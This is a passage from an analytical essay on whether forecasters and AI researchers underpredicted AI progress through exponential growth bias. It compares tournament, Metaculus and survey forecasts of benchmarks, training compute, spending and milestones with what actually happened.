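We can't learn much about calibration from a single event either. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of many events should see about one in 43 happen, and one who gives 8.6% should see about one in 12, so the experts' 8.6% isn't much of an error on its own. The result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 3.7, but that is modest evidence from one question.

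The forecasters had no curve to go on, but they knew that the Olympiad is extremely hard for people. Anchoring on that difficulty is a natural explanation for their low probabilities, though the probabilities alone can't confirm it. A forecaster who expected companies to spend their money on more useful things than contest problems would also have given a low probability.

### Base rates and difficulty in the written arguments

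The teams' arguments about more general AI show how participants reasoned without past scores to extrapolate. For one question, they forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

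Many of the arguments for late dates relied on base rates, meaning how often similar predictions had come true. One team traced its internal disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Those who took the long view argued that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, and that most had failed. Others pointed to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, or to signs that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology.

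Superforecasters normally start from a base rate. This usually works well, but it can be hard to choose which past cases count as similar. Most predicted dates for human-level AI had been too early, but language models had been beating benchmarks sooner than expected, and one team cited this to argue for earlier dates. A forecaster who relied on the older record would have predicted too little progress on MATH without making any mistake about growth.

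Forecasters cited difficulty just as often. One team pointed to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work, and expected the last part of general AI development to be slow too. Several thought a system that did well on separate tasks would struggle to combine them.

The teams also discussed exponential growth. One warned that it might be underestimating progress if AI capabilities were about to grow exponentially. The same team noted that earlier methods had advanced quickly and then hit their limits, and that during the fast phase of an S-curve it is "impossible to determine where the inflection point will be". The team thought growth might slow at some unknown point, which is different from assuming that growth is linear.

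Forecasters' written reasons aren't always their real ones. A forecaster can pick a number by feel and then find respectable arguments for it, and in Schonger and Sele's experiment most people recognised the bias in others while showing it themselves. But the participants' other answers don't seem to come from extending a trend, with or without the bias. In a survey after the tournament, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that general AI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it a probability of at least 50% by 2070. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent. If they had been reading dates off an extended trend, even a badly extended one, the two answers should have matched more closely.

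## Forecasts of computing power and spending

Forecasts of computing power and spending are the fairest test of growth bias, because these quantities really have compounded and have no ceiling.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which is about enough to explain the difference (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

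### Adding, a low growth rate, or an expected stop

Forecasters may underpredict growth because they add last year's increase each year instead of multiplying, because they multiply by too small a factor, or because they expect growth to stop when companies run out of money or chips. The table shows how each error affects a forecast of spending that has just grown by a factor of 3.5, with today's spending set to 1.

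| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 3.5 times a year | 3.5 | 12 | 525 |
| Forecaster adds last year's increase | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Forecaster multiplies by 1.9 a year | 1.9 | 3.6 | 25 |
| Forecaster expects growth to stop after 2 years | 3.5 | 12 | 12 |

Adding instead of multiplying is linearization. Expecting growth to stop is a belief about budgets or factories, and it may be wrong without any confusion about compounding. A forecast growth rate that is too low is harder to classify. It could come from the bias, which Wagenaar and Sagaria model as a shrunken exponent, or from a good reason to expect slower growth.

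### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

In 2019, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament with cash prizes and 111 questions about AI. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023) used these in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* to check whether the crowd had expected too much or too little progress.

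The questions covered test scores, prices and numbers of papers, so Prieto used percentiles to compare errors in different units. The crowd's forecast for each question was a probability distribution, and Prieto found the percentile where the actual result fell. If the crowd was unbiased, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with about a tenth in each tenth of the range. Results bunched near the top mean the crowd's forecasts were too low. Prieto reversed the scale for measures where lower numbers are better, so a high percentile always means faster progress than the crowd expected.

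Across all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly enough that Prieto found no evidence of bias, but the errors differed by category. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that difference. The crowd's overestimates were often large, with more results falling below the 10th percentile of its forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th.

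A crowd with growth bias should have underpredicted compute the most. But some of the compute questions were about how much computing power a dollar would buy on the best graphics card, and others were about the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. None were about training compute. The largest misses came from spikes in graphics-card prices, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Prieto points out that TOP500 machines mostly run numerical simulations, and that some of the fastest have no graphics chips.

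The forecast horizons were also too short to reveal much linearization in a quantity that grows moderately fast. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, a forecast that adds last year's increase again each year is only 11% too low after one year and 25% too low after two. A shortage of graphics cards can easily hide an error of that size.

Growth bias should make errors larger at longer horizons. Prieto found no sign that accuracy depended on the horizon, but this is limited evidence against growth bias. The accuracy score didn't distinguish forecasts that were too high from ones that were too low, and the test pooled all categories. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the effect of horizon from −0.002 to 0.002 points per unit of time. If the unit was a day, as the width of the interval suggests, accuracy could have fallen by 0.7 points for every extra year. That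 is about as large as the crowd's average score of 0.701, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range.

### Too low on training runs, too high on supercomputers

A later set of Metaculus forecasts is a better test because it covered the largest AI training run. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023) appeared on 1 February 2023, about six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Metaculus had asked its public crowd and its Pro Forecasters, a group of its most accurate forecasters, to predict various quantities for 2023, 2025 and later years.

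| | Public crowd, for 2023 | Public crowd, for 2025 | Pro Forecasters, for 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Fastest supercomputer (operations per second) | 1.3 × 10^18 | 4.5 × 10^18 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 |

The public's forecasts for training runs were too low by a factor of about 8, and the Pro Forecasters' by a factor of 17. Both groups' forecasts for supercomputers were too high by a factor of more than two. A general inability to think about compound growth should have lowered the forecasts for supercomputers as well as training runs, so these forecasters must have believed something specific about AI training, or known too little about it.

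The public crowd expected the largest training run to grow fivefold between 2023 and 2025, and the Pro Forecasters expected it to grow 4.5-fold. Both forecasts imply that it would slightly more than double each year. Neither group was extrapolating linearly, because a linear extrapolation repeats a past yearly increase, which can't be larger than the current value, and so can at most triple a quantity in two years.

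Most of the public crowd's error was there from the start. By December 2023, Google had trained Gemini Ultra with about 5 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the crowd's forecast for that year. The largest known run then grew about tenfold by 2025, when xAI trained Grok 4, while the crowd had expected it to grow fivefold. So the crowd was too low by a factor of 3.8 on the level in 2023 and by a factor of 2 on the growth after that. Tenfold in two years is about 3.2 a year, well below the fivefold trend, so people who expected the trend to slow were right about that. (Companies don't publish these figures any more, and there may be larger runs that nobody outside knows about.)

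### Forecasts of spending up to 2050

The forecasts in the 2022 persuasion tournament look much more like the result of growth bias. Participants estimated spending on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the answers into yearly growth rates and compared them with the figures Epoch AI used in a 2023 model of AI timelines.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI in 2023 |
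|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $35 million (for 2024) | $60 million (for 2024) | $60 million (for 2023) |
| Growth in spending per year | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91% |
| Algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude per year | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.65 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. With algorithmic progress of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, developers need 1.6 times less computing power each year to get the same result, and with 0.65 they need 4.5 times less. Only five to seven AI experts answered these questions, so "experts" here means the 14 to 19 experts of every kind who answered.

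The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was too low. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the training cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, from the end of 2024, gives $178 million for the most expensive training run, five times the superforecasters' median. The typical superforecaster had put only a 5% chance on a cost above $70 million. The small Metaculus crowd that answered the later question had newer information and came much closer, with a median of $127.7 million.

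The tournament's forecast for 2024 may have been too low mostly because participants underestimated existing spending, rather than its later growth. Hadshar notes that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had already spent about $50 million on GPT-4 by August 2022. If so, the forecast of $35 million was already too low when the tournament closed. (Altman's figure may include more than the final training run.) Participants couldn't have known about GPT-4, but the question did count unreleased models, and Hadshar found no sign that they had allowed for any.

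Hadshar calculates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' medians imply spending that doubles every 8.4 years. This is growth of 8.6% a year, from $35 million in 2024 to roughly $300 million in 2050. If spending grew 3.5-fold each year, the same proportional increase would take 21 months, and spending that started at $178 million would pass $300 million in five months.

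The range of 6.4% to 11% understates how unsure the superforecasters were, because it comes from comparing low forecasts for 2024 with low ones for 2050, and high ones with high ones. But growth from their median for 2024 to their 95th percentile for 2050, about $1 billion, is still only 14% a year, so the conclusion hardly changes.

The superforecasters predicted less growth in spending than a straight-line extrapolation would give. Someone who saw spending grow by a factor of 3.5 and then added the same increase every year for 26 years would expect it to end up 20 times higher, which averages 12% a year. The superforecasters expected it to end up less than 9 times higher. People in laboratory experiments sometimes give answers below a straight line too.

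The same numbers also fit a forecaster who expects spending to double three more times and then level off. Some evidence supports this reading. The arguments for low spending came from people who expected less than $40 million for 2024, less than $110 million for 2030 and at most $200 million for 2050. Those limits rise by 18% a year until 2030 and by 3% a year after that. Even a straight line through the first two would reach about $340 million by 2050. These are only upper limits for a group of forecasts, but they suggest that the group expected growth to be mostly over by 2030.

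Epoch AI's researchers were cautious as well. They assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, even though one of their own analyses had found that training costs more than tripled every year between 2009 and 2022. Costs have since kept growing at about that pace, above the top of their range. (The range was meant for the long run, so it may still turn out to be right.)

Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI with Epoch's own inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. The tournament defined transformative AI as AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year. Hadshar found that growth in spending was the biggest reason for the difference. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* almost entirely leaves out the tournament's spending forecasts because those for 2024 and 2030 seemed so wrong. It settles on a doubling time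 of three years for spending, which is still only 26% growth a year.

### What the forecasters wrote about spending

In their written arguments about spending, the teams often compounded growth correctly. One team extrapolated from an older estimate that the cost of the largest experiments was growing extremely fast. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in these experiments was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The team calculated that the largest experiment should have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It added that the same trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the budgets of even the biggest companies.

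This team understood exponential growth well enough to use it as a reason for doubt. It was also right that the old trend was too steep, since later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months. But growth could be slower than tenfold a year and still be far above 8.6%.

Other teams thought growth had already stopped. One wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Others mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, and cheaper chips and better algorithms that might offset the cost of larger models. One team cited Chinchilla, DeepMind's small but well-trained model, and predicted that GPT-4 wouldn't be much larger. Some suspected that the recent spending was just researchers showing off.

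Some of these reasons to expect spending to stop growing were sensible in 2022, but they don't justify a forecast of $300 million for 2050. Microsoft and Google's parent company can afford far more than that. Each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of AI timelines at Open Philanthropy in 2020, also believed that budgets would limit spending. From figures like these, she estimated that a company could spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040.

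Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 may have been too high, and Cotra became less confident in it after technology shares fell in 2022. But extending the $178 million by a year at the current trend gives about $620 million, which is much closer to Cotra's forecast than to the superforecasters'.

Many of the low numbers probably came from anchoring, a more mundane process. One team wrote that the lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", and Hadshar says that many forecasters worked this way. The present costs they started from were out of date, so the anchor itself was too low.

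Growth bias could still have affected the multiplier, even though nobody wrote that spending would rise by the same number of dollars as before. Someone who picks a "modest multiplier" for the next 26 years by feel is doing roughly what Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects did. Intuition about compounding would affect that choice without appearing in the written reasons.

Discussion didn't improve the forecasts. The experts started with much higher forecasts of spending in 2030 than the superforecasters and lowered them considerably after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The experts may have given way because arguments that growth must stop soon include specifics, such as budgets and data shortages, whereas the argument that a trend will continue is mostly that it has continued so far. They may also just have deferred to people with better track records.

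### Algorithms and chip prices

The algorithm question was about ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computing power, an improvement that doubled about every 16 months. Participants had to predict the improvement over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030.

Here the superforecasters clearly multiplied. Their medians imply a doubling every 1.6 years, or 13-fold growth between 2024 and 2030. A straight line can't do better than sevenfold in six years. One team wrote out the calculation: 44-fold in seven years means 8.7-fold in four years and 222-fold in ten, and so improvements of 382 and 9,768 over AlexNet. The arithmetic is correct. (The team did lose some time, because it counted from 2020 although the 44-fold figure dated from May 2019. Counting from then,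 the trend gives about 900 for the end of 2024.)

Forecasters who predicted a lower rate knew the trend and deliberately went below it, and they explained why. One team wrote that a rate like 44-fold is "often very hard to sustain" and that such rates usually fall back towards the average. Others pointed out that nobody had submitted anything to the public leaderboard for efficiency, or that researchers cared more about accuracy.

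Even so, the superforecasters' doubling time of 1.6 years is close to the 1.3 years in the data they had, so most of the gap between their forecast and Epoch AI's seems to come from different evidence. Epoch AI relied partly on an analysis that appeared in December 2022, after the tournament had closed, and its estimate covered language models as well as image classifiers. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra, who expected algorithms to double in efficiency only every 2 to 3.5 years. But Cotra's estimate was for AI in general, where progress is probably slower than on a single test.

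A surprising number of forecasters were wrong about the current price of computing power. Five of the eight people on one team had used an outdated Wikipedia article, and most of the team's forecasts of future prices were worse than what manufacturers had already achieved. The team wrote in its summary that the difference in data "fully explains" why its forecasts for 2024 diverged so widely, and a logarithmic chart would not have corrected the outdated data.

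### When a smaller exponent is reasonable

Wagenaar and Sagaria's β, the share of the true exponent that a person takes into account, can also be calculated for the spending forecasts. The superforecasters' forecast of 8.6% annual growth gives a β of about 0.07 when compared with actual growth of 3.5 times a year. This is within the 0.04 to 0.20 range typical of laboratory subjects, so the superforecasters appear to be a clear example of exponential growth bias.

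But a β of 1 would be absurd here. If $35 million grew by a factor of 3.5 every year from 2024 to 2050, the largest training run would cost about 5 sextillion dollars, tens of millions of times the world's yearly output, so any thoughtful forecaster has to expect growth to slow at some point. Cotra, who reasoned explicitly about budgets, expected spending to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion between 2025 and 2040, which gives a β of about 0.25. That value would be an error in a laboratory experiment, where the growth rate is part of the question, but in a forecast it may just reflect a view about how much money companies have.

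Forecasts of compute today have the same problem. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training a leading model has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Developers have economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and on current trends they will reach that point around 2027. If training time then stops growing and nothing else changes, compute will grow by about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. A forecaster who assumes this slowdown has a β of 0.8, and their forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.7 after three years if developers make up the difference with more chips.

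Chip supply is another reason to expect slower growth. The top companies have expanded faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI warns that they may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on how many chips manufacturers can make. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about 6-fold in 2023. Still, Epoch AI thinks the main trends, including fivefold growth in training compute, will probably continue through 2030.

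## Surveys of AI researchers and judgments of which tasks are hard

Forecasters of training costs could start from a known cost, even if it was out of date. Someone predicting when a machine will write a good school essay has no such number and may rely on how hard the task seems.

The research group AI Impacts asked authors from leading machine learning conferences questions like this in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778), with nearly the same wording each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

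### A date without a growth curve

In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, respondents get a few tasks each and answer in one of two formats. Half give the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a task is feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" means that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves.

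Those curves show how unsure people are about a date, not how they think AI improves. An answer of ten years depends on both how much better someone thinks AI must become and how fast they expect it to improve. Someone who thinks AI must become ten times better at a task, and improves by 26% a year, will answer ten years. So will someone who thinks it must become twice as good and gains a tenth of today's level each year. Only the second person assumes linear growth, but both give the same answer, so we can't use the survey to determine which kind of growth a respondent assumed.

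Grace and colleagues asked one set of questions that comes closer to testing for exponential growth bias. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability AI had covered in their own research area since they started working in it. If AI covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would take another 20 years to reach human level at the same rate. In 2023, the median of these linear projections was 19 years. When asked directly when machines would beat people at every task, respondents gave a date 24 years away. Sixty percent also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

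So researchers had noticed the acceleration, but their direct forecast was still later than the date given by a straight-line extrapolation that ignores it. The later forecast may still be reasonable, because beating people at every task should take longer than reaching human level in one research area.

### Balanced errors in 2016

In 2023, Alexander scored the 2016 forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six of the 32 milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later. The early ones included writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. The late ones included folding laundry and beating the best players of the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds.

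Levermore (2023) judged that AI had met ten of the milestones by February 2023; the respondents had expected about nine by then. Levermore also tested whether different dates would have done better, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

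| Change to the 2016 dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

If growth bias had made the dates too late overall, moving them closer should have improved the score, but it made the score worse. The shuffled dates scored worst, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first. Still, a score of 0.21 is not much better than answering 50% every time, partly because Levermore's method rounded many forecasts down.

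Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only milestones that someone had publicly achieved by January 2022. The 2016 respondents had expected about four, and two were achieved. Those surveyed in 2019 had expected 1.65, and one was achieved. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither suggests underprediction.

### One-sided errors in 2022

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By Alexander's count, AI had met nine of the 32 milestones by 2023, all of them before the median date.

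| Task | Median date given in 2022 | Year met |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2027 | 2022 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 2027 | 2022 |
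| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to unsettled questions | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good history essay for high school | 2025 | 2023 |

A count made in 2023 couldn't have shown any late milestones, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The tally of nine early milestones and no late ones therefore exaggerates the contrast with 2016. But the misses were large. Respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

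AI had met three of the nine milestones before the survey opened, but respondents still placed them in the future. Meikle's lay participants made the same mistake about poker in 2017, and it has nothing to do with compound growth. Respondents may have been unaware of the results, or they may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. The second explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT, which respondents placed four to ten years away.

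The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would manage the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers expected AI to manage Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't done so in 2023.

AI Impacts added some harder tasks to its 2023 survey. Respondents put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, or around 2050, according to a preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

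### When researchers expect human-level AI

Respondents also forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which they thought this was 50% likely barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but by October 2023 it had moved to 2047. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for the 32 shorter-term tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

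In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small could shift this much by chance. AI researchers apparently weren't correcting their forecasts steadily as AI improved, and the big change came after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Epoch AI reports that half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey on progress during 2025 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The respondents, whom Epoch AI describes roughly as junior AI professionals worried about the technology, are not a random sample of researchers.

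The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 28% to a scenario of slow progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises the institute for presenting such figures as probabilities, when the experts had predicted what share of their own panel would later pick each scenario. The institute has since corrected its wording.

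### Python code, school essays and competition mathematics

Three of the tasks show what the researchers may have anchored on. The Putnam competition is an undergraduate mathematics contest that even the best students find difficult.

| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| School history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Gold-level scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students, in 2025 |

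The dates researchers predicted in the 2016 survey follow how hard the tasks are for people. Many teenagers can write a history essay, fewer people can program a sorting algorithm, and hardly anyone can win the Putnam. The error was also largest for the Putnam, probably about 25 years. This resembles the remark made to Steinhardt's group that the MATH benchmark was too hard to be useful.

By 2022, how hard a task is for humans no longer explained when researchers expected AI to do it. Their median forecast for the Putnam math competition was five years away, the same as for folding laundry. The Putnam forecast had shifted long before ChatGPT, with the 2019 respondents putting it 29 years earlier than the 2016 group had.

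AI's past record fits the 2016 errors better. Game-playing programs were among the field's best-known successes at the time, and respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds and StarCraft within about five years. They expected simple Python code and most of the language tasks to take ten years. Games took longer than expected, while language and code took less time. Planned Obsolescence describes the same pattern and adds that robotics also took longer than expected.

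The questionnaire may have reinforced this kind of anchoring. Grace and colleagues print the full task descriptions used in 2022 and 2023, and several describe AI as it was in about 2015. Respondents read in one that "currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples" to learn to classify something, and in another about an early neural network that couldn't learn to sort long lists. Anyone who took these descriptions as up to date would have started from a picture of AI that was seven or eight years old.

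Alexander suggests a third explanation, based on a joke called Platt's Law, that advanced AI is always 30 years away. If researchers go by a feeling for how many years sound reasonable for a medium-hard task, their predicted dates will move later as time passes. The essay forecast did move, from 2023 to 2025, even though the 2022 group had six more years of evidence. But across all 32 tasks, the typical date moved only three years later in the six years between surveys, half of what a fixed delay would produce. For the Putnam, the predicted delay shrank from 35 years to five.

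The medians also cluster on round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years. Respondents seem to have sorted tasks into a few rough categories, such as "soon" or "fairly soon", with little sign that they extended a trend, whether well or badly.

### Can a fixed bias appear only after 2016?

A fixed cognitive bias should make similar people err in the same direction on the same questions. The dates researchers gave in 2016 weren't too late overall, but many of the dates they gave in 2022 were. The 2016 group may just have been lucky, as a commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* concluded from the 2022 answers. If researchers always say that medium-hard tasks are five to ten years away, they will sometimes be right.

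Defenders of the growth-bias explanation can reply that straight-line forecasts fall further behind when growth is faster, so the same bias could go unnoticed in a slow period and cause large errors in a fast one.

This works for questions about the level something will reach by a given date. The surveys ask for the date at which AI will reach a given level, and there slow growth makes the error larger. Suppose a task requires a tenfold improvement. If ability doubles every year, this takes 3.3 years, and someone who adds the first year's gain again each year expects it to take 9. If ability grows by 20% a year, it takes 12.6 years, and the same person expects 45. (With slow growth, though, it takes longer before anyone can see that the forecast was wrong.)

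Straight-line and exponential forecasts give nearly the same date when AI is almost good enough at a task already, but they diverge when the task is many doublings away. Growth bias should therefore mostly affect long forecasts, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2016, the three tasks with the latest median forecasts were proving publishable theorems (2066), the Putnam competition (2051) and writing a bestselling novel (2046), and the 2022 respondents moved these three earlier by more than any others. But forecasters who anchored on how hard tasks are for humans would produce the same pattern.

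The errors in the 2022 survey are harder to blame on growth bias, because AI had already met the milestones or was months away from meeting them. Compounding makes almost no difference over such a short time, so respondents must have misjudged how good AI already was.

Fast growth can still explain why outdated knowledge became a bigger problem. A researcher whose knowledge of language models is two years old will make much larger errors when progress is fast than when it is slow, even if they understand compounding perfectly.

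### Asking for years or for probabilities

The format of a question can strongly affect forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked for a number of years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so format must have caused most of this 17-year gap, which is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

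Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019 and report that asking for years made the forecasts 57% shorter. (Their model predicts the logarithm of the number of years, so their coefficient of −0.57 actually means about 43% shorter.)

Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Respondents who based both dates on the same projection of AI progress should have given similar answers.

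The experts behind these medians also disagreed widely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the questions about tasks and occupations and found that a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

The effect is less consistent for individual milestones. Levermore checked ten milestones from the 2016 survey and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

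These choices affect the scoring of the 2016 forecasts. Levermore used only the answers from people who were asked to give a year, and Alexander's medians are mostly the same. On those figures, the researchers expected AI to win at poker in 2019, and it did. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers differently and got mid-2021, which is two years too late. For beating professional testers at all Atari video games, the two methods give 2026 and late 2033, respectively.

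People also disagree about whether AI has met some milestones. Zhang and colleagues say that DeepMind's program Agent57 met the Atari milestone in March 2020, a few months after the 2019 respondents had predicted 2024. Alexander and Levermore both listed that milestone as unmet in 2023. Alexander counts the school essay milestone as met in 2023, but Levermore judged it unmet that February. For transcribing speech as well as a person can, Alexander gives 2022 in one table and marks the milestone as unmet in another.

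The word "feasible" makes such disputes harder to settle, because a laboratory might have been able to do something it never tried. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked in 2019 when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public. That is easier to check, but it should also give later dates, so a later date in 2019 doesn't necessarily mean researchers had become more pessimistic. Even so, the predicted dates for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones were earlier than in 2016.

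## The 2025 AI Digest survey of benchmarks and revenue

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people took a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. They forecast scores on a handful of benchmarks, and the revenue of three AI companies, for the end of 2025. They could see recent scores, and many of them extended a trend, which the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys seldom seem to have done.

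AI Digest found respondents mostly through its newsletter and its followers on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction. Respondents expected human-level AI early, so they already believed AI was advancing quickly, and presumably most had heard of scaling laws. Unfamiliarity with the field is therefore a poor explanation for the cases where they still predicted too little progress, which makes the survey a cleaner test than usual of the other explanations.

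### Five benchmark forecasts

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
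|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (at first 55%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% (at first 2%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the starting scores changed a lot during the survey because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December, after about a third of the respondents had answered. The RE-Bench score also rose, from 0.60 to 0.61.

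Epoch AI calls the median forecasts mostly accurate, except for Cybench. But it first reported OSWorld's outcome as 66.3% and later corrected this to 72.6%, which makes OSWorld a second clear miss. Four of the five medians were below the outcome, two of them only barely. Five coin flips give at least four heads about 19% of the time, so the direction of the errors isn't much evidence of bias.

OSWorld is a good place to look for linearization, since the scores were low and still rising fast. The record went from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% by the end of the year. At that pace, a straight line reaches about 43% at the end of 2025 and a logistic curve about 54%. The median respondent said 60%. People who had drawn a straight line through the scores would have ended up far lower, and even the logistic curve was too cautious. (The outcome is a bit soft, because OSWorld's maintainers changed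 most of the tasks in July 2025.)

The 40% median forecast for FrontierMath in the table is close to the outcome only because it pools two groups with large errors in opposite directions. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points below the eventual outcome, or around 11%, and the median made after o3 was about 10 points above it, or around 51%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that o3's score had beaten the early group's forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over.

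The jump explanation predicts this pattern. The early group could not have extrapolated a rise from 2% to 24% within a month, and the late group seems to have expected more such jumps. Epoch AI's reviewer made the same mistake in May 2025, predicting a score clearly above 50%. The reviewer also thought 75% would have been a reasonable guess, because about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level. Judging by difficulty led the reviewer to expect too much from AI, though it usually leads people to expect too little.

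### SWE-bench Verified and the steep part of the curve

Respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7 points. Some argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and others that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach "the steep part of the s-curve", which led them to forecast scores near 90%.

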